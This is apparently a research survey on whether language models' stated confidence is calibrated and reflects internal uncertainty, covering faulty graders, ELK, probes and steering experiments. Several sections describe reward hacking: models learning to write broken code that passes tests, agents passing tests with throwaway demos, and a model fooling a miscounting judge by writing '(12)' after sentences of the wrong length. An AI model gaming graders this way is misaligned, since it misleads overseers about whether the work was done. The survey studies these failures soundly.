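RLCR's reward removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but it compares the model's confidence with the grader's mark, which may be wrong. A proper scoring rule teaches a model to state its probability of being marked right, which equals its probability of being right only if the grader is accurate. Researchers often treat the two as the same. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, defines a correct solution as one that a verifier (grader) marks correct, then interprets the model's confidence as the probability that the solution is correct.

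### Calibrated to the grader

Suppose a model writes programs, 60% of them work, and an automatic test suite grades them. The tests pass 95% of the working programs and 25% of the broken ones, whose faults they miss. The overall pass rate is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.67. If the model can't tell its working programs from its broken ones, it gets the best score by stating 67% confidence in each one, which is 7 points too high.

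Now suppose the model learns to write broken programs that pass the tests 80% of the time. It writes broken programs as often as before, but the tests catch fewer of them. The pass rate is now 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80 = 0.89, so the model scores best by reporting 89% confidence.

| | Broken programs pass 25% of the time | Broken programs pass 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that work | 60% | 60% |
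| Best-scoring confidence | 67% | 89% |
| ECE, measured with the tests | 0 | 0 |
| True gap between confidence and success | 7 points | 29 points |
| Brier score, measured with the tests | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| True Brier score | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Average RLCR reward | 0.45 | 0.79 |

A developer who relies on the tests sees perfect calibration throughout and a Brier score that improves by half. RLCR's average reward also rises, because it equals the square of the pass rate. In this case, the property that discourages deliberate failure also rewards the model for writing broken programs that pass the tests.

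Better self-knowledge wouldn't solve this. A model that could identify all of its broken programs would still score best by reporting 25% confidence in them at first and 80% later, because those are the rates at which they pass.

Graders can also be too strict. If a grader passes no broken programs but only 80% of working ones, the best-scoring report is 48%, 12 points below the true 60%. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, give the example of a mathematics checker that compares text and rejects a correct formula because the answer key writes it differently.

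Coding agents sometimes pass tests without doing the job. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could use the tests while working passed them with a throwaway demo, while the software library they had been asked for was unused or missing. Graders of general questions can also be quite poor. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a comparison with human labels in which a rule-based grader had an AUROC of 0.61 and a model-based grader 0.69. The tests in the example start at an AUROC of 0.85 and fall to 0.58.

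### People learn their examiner's standards too

A student who practises on one teacher's old exams learns what that teacher marks right, including the teacher's mistakes. If the student's confidence then matches the marks, it has the same fault as the model's confidence, because it will be high for wrong answers that the grader marks right.

But people usually have less opportunity than a model to learn a grader's weaknesses, because they make far fewer scored attempts and so are less likely to produce a wrong answer that passes. People also tend to get other evidence of whether they were right, while a model trained with RLCR gets only the mark. A programmer whose broken code passes the tests may hear from users when it crashes, and a student may notice that a textbook contradicts the answer key.

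This is a difference of degree, because people sometimes lack other evidence too. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a way to score people's forecasts about scientific claims when the true answer isn't available. The method builds a stand-in for the truth from all the participants' predictions and corrects for the stand-in's estimated error rates. It works only under certain assumptions, and if most participants share a mistake, the stand-in may contain it as well.

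### Experiments with faulty graders

Few studies directly test confidence training with a faulty grader. The closest is *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026). Khan and Misri trained Laya, a small model that picks one of several named options, such as which department should handle a support ticket, and gives each option a probability. They replaced some of the labels on its 2,818 training examples with random wrong ones, then tested it on 1,065 examples whose labels they had not changed.

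| Wrong labels in training | Change in accuracy | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | +6.6 points |
| 10% | −0.2 points | −4.6 points |
| 20% | −3.4 points | −12.3 points |
| 40% | −8.7 points | −24.3 points |

With 40% wrong labels, the model was right about 78% of the time but only about 54% confident on average. Its answers would have matched those labels about half the time, so its confidence was much closer to its rate of agreement with the labels than to its true accuracy. With 10% wrong labels, accuracy barely changed, but average confidence went from too high to too low. The expected calibration error (ECE) stayed near its original value because it doesn't measure whether confidence is too high or too low.

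Khan and Misri ran each noise level only once, and Laya's probabilities come from its internal scores rather than from a written statement. The experiment supports the general mechanism, but we can't infer how large the effect would be in a chatbot.

A model often stays accurate despite grading errors that would distort its confidence. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs. For randomly chosen problems, they reversed the test results of all its attempts. With up to 20% of results reversed, the model's average test score stayed within 1 point of the 89% it reached with none reversed. At 30%, the score fell by about 2 points. They had only 90 test problems, so the true losses could be larger.

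Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rate or Fate?* why accuracy is so robust to grading errors. In their mathematical model of training, accuracy improves as long as right answers pass more often than wrong ones, and the difference between the two pass rates affects only how fast it improves. In the worked example, that difference falls from 0.70 to 0.15, so the programs could still improve, but more slowly.

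Grading errors that don't harm a model's accuracy can still distort its reported confidence, because any change in the pass rates changes the confidence level that scores best. If a grader reverses 20% of its marks at random, an answer with a 90% chance of being right has only a 74% chance of being marked right, so the model scores best by reporting 74%. Evidence that noisy graders can train accurate models therefore doesn't show that they can train calibrated ones.

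A model used as a grader doesn't make random mistakes, either. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the tests with a model that predicted whether each program would pass, the best score fell from 90% to 87% with a 30-billion-parameter grader and to 70% with a 4-billion-parameter one.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) describes a case much like the worked example. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without seeing the answer key. Zhou trained the model to produce more of the answers it had accepted, and used the key only to measure the results. The required format discouraged the model from writing out its reasoning, which kept accuracy low.

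| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |
| All answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were right | 21% | 20% |

Zhou didn't train the model to state its confidence. If someone had used the judge's marks to do so, a model that always stated 94% confidence would have looked perfectly calibrated while getting only 20% of its answers right.

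The judge's reward seems to have caused the problem, since a model rewarded for matching the answer key became slightly more accurate and no better at fooling the judge. Adding judges helped only partly. A panel of models from three companies still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. The gap between the pass rate and accuracy was much smaller when the model could reason in writing and started out about 84% accurate, because the gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers.

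A more accurate grader reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a weak grader, which agreed with a panel of reference models on 76–82% of judgments, with a strong one that agreed on 92%. When models were trained with the weak grader, their reward on medical and science questions rose sharply, but the panel's scores improved much less. The strong grader narrowed this gap but still gave credit that the panel would not have given.

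*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. A model wrote an answer and then a "confession", a report on whether it had followed each instruction. The researchers rewarded the confession only for honesty. One task prescribed the number of words in each sentence. The judge grading the answers was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the confessions, graded by the same judge, became almost 100% accurate.

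Barak and colleagues argue that a judge can easily verify a fault once the model points it out. Verification is probably harder when the model reports a probability, because "70% confident" doesn't give the judge a specific fault to check. They also found that models confessed less reliably when they had failed through confusion rather than on purpose, and those are the failures for which users most need an accurate confidence figure.

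### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an older form of this worry, using a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and people choose the actions whose predicted video looks good. Some actions would let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. To predict the video correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering internally.

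The researchers want to train a "reporter", an added part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters could do well in those cases.

- A direct translator reports what the system has worked out about the diamond.
- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

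If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people mislabel some cases, the human simulator scores better because it copies their mistakes.

With confidence training, the direct translator would state the chance that a program works, and the human simulator would state the chance that the grader will pass it. In the worked example these are 60% and 67%, and the scoring rule favours 67%. Christiano and colleagues' argument also applies when every training mark is correct, because a model could learn to predict the grader on easy tasks, look perfectly honest, and then be wrong on tasks too difficult for anyone to grade.

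The argument shows only that this could happen. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. They also hoped to find a method that avoids the problem even in the worst case, which has proved difficult. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers depend more on the system's internal state. A human simulator could still do well by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among beliefs a person might hold.

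### Finding out what the grader misses

Developers can collect evidence that the grader doesn't provide, for example by running hidden tests that play no part in the reward. Zhou's hidden answer key exposed the problem while the judge's marks kept improving. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents wrote their own tests while building software in stages. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it passed the hidden tests only 52.7% of the time, or 24.5% if the previous stage had failed.

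But once developers reward a model for passing the hidden tests, those tests become part of the grader, and the model can exploit them in the same way. *Checking the Checkers* adds that a better judge applies the criteria more accurately but doesn't fix criteria that reward the wrong thing.

Grades based on later outcomes, such as whether a program crashes in use or a predicted event happens, are harder to game. The geopolitical forecasters, for example, were graded on what actually happened. But these outcomes take time to arrive, and a program may have no crash reports only because nobody uses it.

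Developers can also pay experts to check a random sample of the marks. With 100 checks, the typical chance error in the success rate is about 5 points, which is small enough to show that a model stating 89% confidence is right only 60% of the time, but too large to reliably distinguish 67% from 60%. With 1,000 checks, the error is about 1.5 points. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a guide to adjusting Laya's confidence, recommends a similar audit, which involves independently relabeling a sample, removing the items where the labels disagree and seeing whether the calibration results change.

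Planted errors are the most useful for correcting the score. A developer runs the grader on some programs known to work and some known to be broken, and counts how many of each pass. In the example, the true success rate is (0.67 − 0.25)/(0.95 − 0.25) = 0.60. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, prove that a scoring rule corrected in this way rewards honest reports just as a proper scoring rule would if it used the true answers. The correction fails only if right and wrong answers pass equally often, since the marks then contain no information about which answers are right. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate ECE without any true labels.

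The correction needs up-to-date pass rates, and Rad and colleagues note that these may drift as the model and the grader change. Suppose the model's broken programs now pass 80% of the time, but the developer still assumes 25%. The corrected figure is (0.89 − 0.25)/0.70 = 0.91, which is worse than no correction. Even with the right pass rates, a 1-point error in measuring the 89% would move the corrected figure by almost 7 points, because broken programs now pass almost as often as working ones.

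Planted errors must resemble the model's current mistakes, because the tests may still catch most programs that a person broke by hand while missing the faulty ones the model has learned to write. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), in which a model grades its own work, deals with this by training the model's grading on labelled examples that include its recent failures. It also penalises the model for accepting answers that should fail.

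Zhou's remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the model's, which reduced the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1%. This requires a judge that can solve the problem itself, so it may not help with problems that are too hard for the judge.

### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Good calibration may not reflect any knowledge, even when all the grading is correct. In 1998, Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can make rain forecasts that are sure to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, call this result "classic and surprising". The result depends on three conditions.

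1. The forecaster makes many forecasts in sequence and learns each outcome before making the next.
2. The guarantee is for the long run. Early forecasts may be badly calibrated, but the error becomes as small as desired as forecasts accumulate.
3. The forecaster chooses partly at random. The weather may depend on the method and on all past forecasts, but not on today's random choice.

*U-Calibration* (2023) shows why the forecaster needs to randomize. If an opponent controlled the weather and could predict each forecast, they could keep it dry whenever the forecast chance of rain was 50% or more and make it rain whenever it was less. Every forecast would then be wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

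*Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022) describes one version of the method, published by Foster in 1999, in which the forecaster chooses at random between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose it has rained on more than 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and on less than 40% of the days with a 40% forecast. Rain today would make the record worse if the forecaster says 30% and better if they say 40%. A dry day would do the opposite. Using only their own record, the forecaster can set the odds of choosing each forecast so that the expected gains and losses cancel whether or not it rains.

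A model taking an ordinary calibration test can't use this method, because it doesn't learn the outcomes between questions. But if it knows its average success rate, it can state that rate for every question. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that ECE can even give this a better score than honest forecasts. Suppose the true chance of rain varies evenly from 0% to 100%, and a forecaster states it exactly each time. If no two forecasts are the same, each forms its own group with a single outcome. An honest 70% misses by 30 or 70 points, and the average gap over all forecasts is about 33 points. Someone who always says 50% has a gap near zero. Grouping similar forecasts reduces this penalty for honesty, which is one reason researchers do it.

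A model can also get a low ECE because its training failed. In *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026), a network that had learned almost nothing gave nearly the same probability to every possible sign, and its ECE was 0.0001.

Foster and Hart recommend judging experts by the Brier score instead, because it also rewards discrimination.

### Equal calibration, unequal information

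In October 2026, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, showed how much ECE can hide. They tested five small Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions and compared three signals of confidence:

- the confidence the model stated in words;
- the agreement among ten answers to the same question;
- the output of a probe, a simple statistical model that reads the model's internal activity before it answers.

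Stated confidence, the probe and agreement were almost equally well calibrated, with ECEs of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043 respectively. The researchers had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst. Agreement did, however, have more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

Resolution is another name for the discrimination term in the Brier score. To compute it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, subtract the overall success rate from each group's success rate, square the differences and average the squares. If every group has the same success rate, the confidence figures contain no useful information and the resolution is 0.

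These figures came from partly different questions for each signal, so Ghosh and colleagues also compared all three signals on the same 842 questions. The models got 28% of those questions right.

| | ECE | Resolution (higher is better) | Typical distance of a group from the 28% average | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 18 points | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 23 points | 0.152 |
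| Agreement among answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 25 points | 0.147 |

Here stated confidence had the best ECE but the worst Brier score. A developer who chose a signal by ECE alone would pick the one least useful for deciding which answers to check.

The low ECE is mostly due to how the researchers processed the models' responses. They converted verbal labels, such as "fairly confident", into probabilities and then adjusted these to match success rates on other questions. After that, most of the figures were close to the average success rate. When asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead, the models gave 90 or more in 87% of their responses. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also finds that stated confidence has worse calibration and resolution than a probe.

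Agreement among answers isn't always a better signal than stated confidence, though. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two other models on 100 trivia questions and corrected for errors in the answer key. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers. The models made only nine and eight mistakes, so these figures are imprecise. Measuring agreement can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, and in six of those 17 mistakes, all the further answers agreed with the wrong one.

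## Whether stated confidence reflects a model's internal uncertainty

Comparing a model's stated confidence with its accuracy can't show where the confidence comes from. A model could contain good information about how likely it is to be right but not use it when it states its confidence, or it could accurately report a poor internal judgment. To tell these cases apart, researchers look for signals of uncertainty inside the model and test whether the stated confidence depends on them. These tests should start with models that have had no calibration training, because the training might create that dependence.

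### Three ways to measure internal uncertainty

The most direct measure of a model's internal uncertainty is its output probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a model gives each option a probability before it picks one, and researchers treat the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. These probabilities are often too high, so researchers divide the scores used to calculate them by a constant tuned on other questions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used a constant of 4.1 for GPT-4o. On a question with two options, this would turn a probability of 99% into about 75%.

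Output probabilities are harder to use when a model writes its own answer, because "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" mean the same thing but have separate probabilities. Researchers therefore often ask the model a question several times and measure how much the answers agree. To calculate one such measure, semantic entropy, they group the answers by meaning and measure how widely the answers are spread across the groups. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is 0 if ten answers all mean the same thing, 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.3 if all ten differ in meaning.

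Counting how often a model gives its most common answer can overstate its consistency. If a model gives each of two answers half the time, the more common one will make up about 62% of ten attempts on average, because chance favours one or the other. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* by picking the most common answer in one batch of attempts and counting how often it appears in another. With five commercial models, this measure had a lower calibration error than stated confidence in the large majority of comparisons.

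A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a small test in which three Claude models answered 48 difficult science questions ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most consistent, with 94% agreement on average, but its most common answer was right on 58% of the questions. The less consistent Sonnet 4.6 was right on 63%.

The third measure is a probe. Researchers record a model's activations on many questions, grade its answers, and fit a formula that predicts the grades from the activations. A probe can find information that is absent from the output, but it may also pick up something other than self-knowledge, such as the question's wording. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, and compared them with a program that only counted the words in the question.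 In 9 of 11 tests on factual questions, the word counts predicted disagreement at least as well as the probe did at the earliest layer where it worked.

Probes did better at deeper layers, but they may partly measure how hard the question looks. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* describes a probe that was well calibrated but poor at selecting answers. This would be expected if the probe mainly measured difficulty, which is the same for every answer to a question.

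### What steering and patching can show

A probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a model is often wrong about chemistry. Its activations will differ between chemistry questions and others, and a probe can use that difference to predict mistakes even if the model states the same confidence for every subject.

Researchers test whether a model uses its internal uncertainty when stating its confidence by changing its activations and checking whether the stated confidence changes too. In activation steering, they subtract the model's average activations on low-confidence questions from its average on high-confidence ones, then add the difference to its activations as it works on a new question. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of the model into another. If the stated confidence shifts toward that of the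 first run while the question and answer stay the same, the copied activations help to produce it.

### An accurate signal that the stated figure misses

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested three small models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) on mathematics, general knowledge and trivia. They prompted the models in three ways: to answer only, to rate their chance of success without answering, and to state their confidence and then solve the problem.

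In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe that read the activations before the model began to answer predicted its success rate over many attempts at each question, with a correlation of 0.80. Another probe predicted the confidence that the model would state. The two probes relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for the same direction, stayed below 0.04.

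Two signals can be correlated even if their directions are perpendicular. Height and weight, for example, are perpendicular axes on a chart, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Miao and Ungar therefore removed the ten directions that best predicted stated confidence, and the success probe kept 72–96% of its predictive power. The signals seem to be largely separate in this model.

The alignment also depended on the prompt. When Qwen only rated its chances, the direction for high confidence partly aligned with the direction for high success, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes signs of effort for signs of competence. But the prompt asked for the confidence before the solution, and they recorded the activations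 before the model wrote anything, so the reversal can't come from the written reasoning. It could come from preparing to do both tasks.

Steering changed the stated confidence as intended. On mathematics problems, it moved Mistral's average confidence from 65% to as low as 23% or as high as 99%. Miao and Ungar then adjusted the amount of steering for each question so that the stated confidence would match the success probe's prediction. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral, from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen.

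The researchers conclude that the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it when stating their confidence. The experiment shows that the activations contain enough information for good calibration. But the researchers needed graded answers to find that information, and they connected it to the stated confidence themselves. The probe may also mostly measure the difficulty of the problem, as the word-count results suggest other probes do.

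### Confidence that forms just after the answer

A model might work out its confidence only when someone asks for it, or it might do so automatically as it answers and retrieve the result later. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities mainly on Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions. They looked at the model's activations at the line break right after the answer. Activations can't depend on later text, so these couldn't reflect the request for a confidence rating, which came after the line break.

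Several experiments suggest that the model had already formed its confidence there.

- Steering at the line break raised or lowered the stated confidence, while steering at the very next position had no effect.
- When the researchers replaced the activations for the answer with averages from other questions, confidence fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought some of it back.
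- When they copied the activations at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same.
- When they stopped the model from looking back at the question and answer as it was about to state its confidence, little changed. Blocking its view of the line break changed the stated figure in about 21% of cases, compared with about 10% for a control position.

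The researchers could also read confidence and correctness from positions where steering had no effect, so a successful probe alone doesn't show what information a model uses.

Steering at the point where the model chooses the first word of its answer also had no effect on stated confidence. Several measures based on output probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, compared with 38% for the activations at the line break. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates its finished answer rather than just reporting how probable its words were.

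That evaluation wasn't especially accurate. The stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average output probability of the answer's words. Still, the experiments are strong evidence that stated confidence depends on something the model computes about its answer. The main results also held for Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models in which Miao and Ungar had found largely separate signals for success and stated confidence.

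### Two partial readings of a richer signal

If a model's stated confidence reflects its internal uncertainty, it should affect what the model does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options, then rated its confidence in each answer in a separate step. Later, it saw the same questions with a fifth option, to decline to answer.

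GPT-4o declined 57% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 64% to 69%. Its output probabilities and its stated confidence each helped predict which questions it would decline, beyond what the other could predict alone. The same was true of the other three models. The two measures were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

The researchers then examined Gemma's activations just before it chose an answer. These explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in probability-based confidence. After the researchers accounted for the activations, knowing one measure did little to improve their predictions of the other. They interpret this to mean that both measures incompletely capture a single, richer signal.

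This seems to conflict with the finding that activations before the answer are only weakly related to stated confidence. The tasks may explain the difference, since the model in the trivia experiment hadn't yet produced an answer to evaluate, whereas here it had already read all four options. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues also measured what they could predict from the activations before the answer, but didn't test whether changing those activations would alter the stated confidence.

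They did test whether steering there would change Gemma's decisions. Gemma declined 28% of the questions without steering, 66.5% when steered toward low confidence, and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. This is good evidence that something like confidence controls the decision. However, the researchers built the steering direction partly from the probability the model gave to declining, so some effect on declining was to be expected.

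The richer signal did not reliably indicate which answers were right. A probe of Gemma's activations before the answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for its output probabilities. Miao and Ungar's conclusion that the knowledge is present but unreported therefore doesn't seem to hold for every task. Even if Gemma had perfectly reported what the researchers could find inside it, its stated confidence would not have predicted very accurately which of these answers were right.

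### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026), Kumaran asked whether a model's stated confidence is an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Four models (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) answered multiple-choice questions without written reasoning and rated their confidence. They were not told about the next step, in which they saw their own answers and decided whether to show each one to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know".

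The table compares stated confidence, on a scale of labelled categories, with output probabilities. Kumaran used AUROC to calculate how well each predicted the decision and how well each predicted correctness.

| | Stated confidence | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for correctness | 0.53–0.65 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Median gap (AUROC for the decision minus AUROC for correctness) | 0.13 | 0.02 |
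| Median AUROC for correctness after removing what the two measures share | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| Median AUROC for the decision after removing what the two measures share | 0.64 | 0.63 |

When the models gave a number from 0 to 100 instead, the median gap was 0.20.

A gap between how well stated confidence predicts decisions and how well it predicts correctness doesn't by itself show that confidence reflects something other than correctness. Suppose a person's chance of being right varies evenly from 0% to 100% across questions. They always state that chance exactly, and they stand by an answer whenever the chance is above 50%. Their stated confidence perfectly predicts which answers they stand by (an AUROC of 1). It predicts correctness with an AUROC of only 0.83, a gap of 0.17, because answers with a 70% chance of being right are still wrong 30% of the time.

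Kumaran recognises this problem, and the last two rows of the table address it by showing what each measure predicts after removing what it shares with the other. The remaining part of stated confidence still predicted the decision but no longer predicted correctness. If it had been extra evidence about the answer, it should have predicted both.

Activations in Gemma 4 gave similar results. Right after the answer, before the model was asked whether to show it to a user, a probe predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers.

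Kumaran interprets stated confidence as the model's readiness to commit to its answer. This may not differ from ordinary confidence as much as it seems to. Someone who is sincerely but wrongly convinced of an answer will state high confidence and stand by it, so their confidence will predict whether they keep the answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. The experiment can't easily distinguish readiness to commit from a mistaken belief about being right. Kumaran accepts that an inaccurate estimate can still count as confidence, and claims only that stated confidence tracks the model's later behaviour more closely than it tracks whether the answer is correct.

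### Three readings of the gap

The sceptical reading is that stated confidence has no real connection to internal uncertainty. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and output probabilities on individual questions across 30 openly available models. Ghosh and colleagues found an even weaker relationship (0.086) between stated confidence and the other signals they measured in small Qwen2.5 models.

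In those small models, confidence ratings from 0 to 100 barely correlated with ratings in words (0.13). Ghosh and colleagues also let the models decline to answer when a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 2. Answering then has a better expected score than declining whenever the chance of being right is above 67%. Yet the models declined to answer 27% of the questions on which they had stated at least 90% confidence.

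A weak correlation can also mean that a model's figures vary too little to convey much information. If a model answers "90" or "95" almost every time, its figures can't track anything closely. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the variation between models came from how widely their figures were spread, and describe stated confidence as a lossy channel for internal confidence. The steering and patching results are also strong evidence against the sceptical reading, at least for Gemma 3 27B. If its stated confidence were only a habit of speech, copying activations from another question should not have moved it in a predictable direction.

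Miao and Ungar interpret their results to mean that the model has an accurate internal signal but reports it inaccurately. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) supports this interpretation with a different task. A probe could detect when a model was working from corrupted input, while the model's stated confidence reflected only whether the output looked plausible. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) found that probes were also much better calibrated than stated confidence in models predicting real-world events.

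The third interpretation, Kumaran's, is that the model faithfully reports something other than correctness. This fits the evidence that confidence forms after the answer and predicts later decisions. It doesn't easily explain the results from the small Qwen2.5 models, whose stated confidence was almost unrelated to their decisions to answer.

The studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things. Miao and Ungar recorded activations before the model answered, when it could only predict how it would do. Kumaran and both groups of colleagues had models rate answers they had already given. Kumaran found almost no information about correctness in Gemma 4 at the end of the question (AUROC 0.53), but more after the answer. Miao and Ungar's probe predicted success over many attempts, which depends heavily on how hard the question is, while Kumaran's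 predicted whether one particular answer was right.

The most plausible account combines the second and third readings. A capable model evaluates its answer after giving it, and its stated confidence depends on that evaluation. But the evaluation is only moderately accurate, and the stated figure leaves out some of the information elsewhere in the model. How much it leaves out depends on the task, the prompt and the model.

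### Whether this extends to the strongest models

Companies don't publish the weights of the strongest commercial models, so outside researchers can't steer or probe them and have to rely on their behaviour. The evidence about models' internal workings therefore comes mostly from open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, and Miao and Ungar say their results may not hold at larger scales.

The behavioural evidence suggests that stated confidence becomes more informative as models improve. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares models that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The average AUROC of stated confidence was 0.54 for specialised open models, 0.60 for general open models, and 0.68 for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zhang and colleagues found that among models without instruction tuning, stated confidence matched output probabilities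 more closely in larger models, but among instruction-tuned models, the match stayed flat or got worse with size.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. The results for the others varied widely, and five models scored worse than someone who guessed at random and always stated 25%. Newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

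Words of doubt remain unreliable even in strong models. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model uses phrases such as "I think" consistently in its own way. They measured how well the model's repeated answers agreed when it used each phrase, then used the average for that phrase to predict agreement on other questions. For GPT-5, the typical error was 11 percentage points on questions from the same dataset and 26 points on questions from other datasets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 8 and 12 points.

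Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering and are closer to today's best systems. The models included Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, and the tasks ranged from factual questions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Stated confidence again predicted the decision better than correctness, with a median gap of 0.16.

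But output probabilities lost their advantage, and stated confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make. A reasoning model has usually settled on its final answer before writing it, so the answer's probability is close to 100% even if the model went back and forth while reasoning. The clear contrast between an accurate internal signal and a poor report may therefore be partly specific to models that answer without reasoning first.

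Written reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal the basis for confidence either. Sarfati and colleagues found that forecasting models made to answer immediately gave largely the same forecasts and confidence as they did after reasoning. The researchers also removed news articles that had strongly influenced a forecast. In 23% of these cases, the forecast changed but the written reasoning didn't. Their main models had extra training in forecasting, so other reasoning models may behave differently.

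Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model stored its confidence right after the answer, as the other models did. Disrupting it there had little effect, apparently because the reasoning contained other copies of the same information. It is reasonable to expect stronger models to form confidence in a similar way, but nobody outside the companies that build them can check this directly.

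### Human confidence is indirect too

People don't have direct access to their chances of being right either. According to the psychologist Asher Koriat, whose work on reasons for confidence helped make the case for calibration training, people infer their confidence from cues. These include how easily an answer comes to mind and how consistently the considerations they think of support it.

Koriat calls this second idea the self-consistency model. Suppose someone has to say whether Sydney or Canberra is the capital of Australia. They think of Sydney's size, fame, harbour and Olympic Games, and have only one vague memory that favours Canberra. They choose Sydney and feel confident because four of the five things that came to mind support it. Their confidence accurately reflects that agreement, even though the capital is Canberra.

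Most people draw on similar knowledge, so the same considerations tend to occur to them. Koriat therefore expects confidence to depend on how popular an answer is rather than directly on whether it is right, which he calls the consensuality principle. On most questions the popular answer is correct, so confidence is a useful guide, but on misleading questions people can be more confident when they are wrong than when they are right. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which is about models' confidence, cites both ideas.

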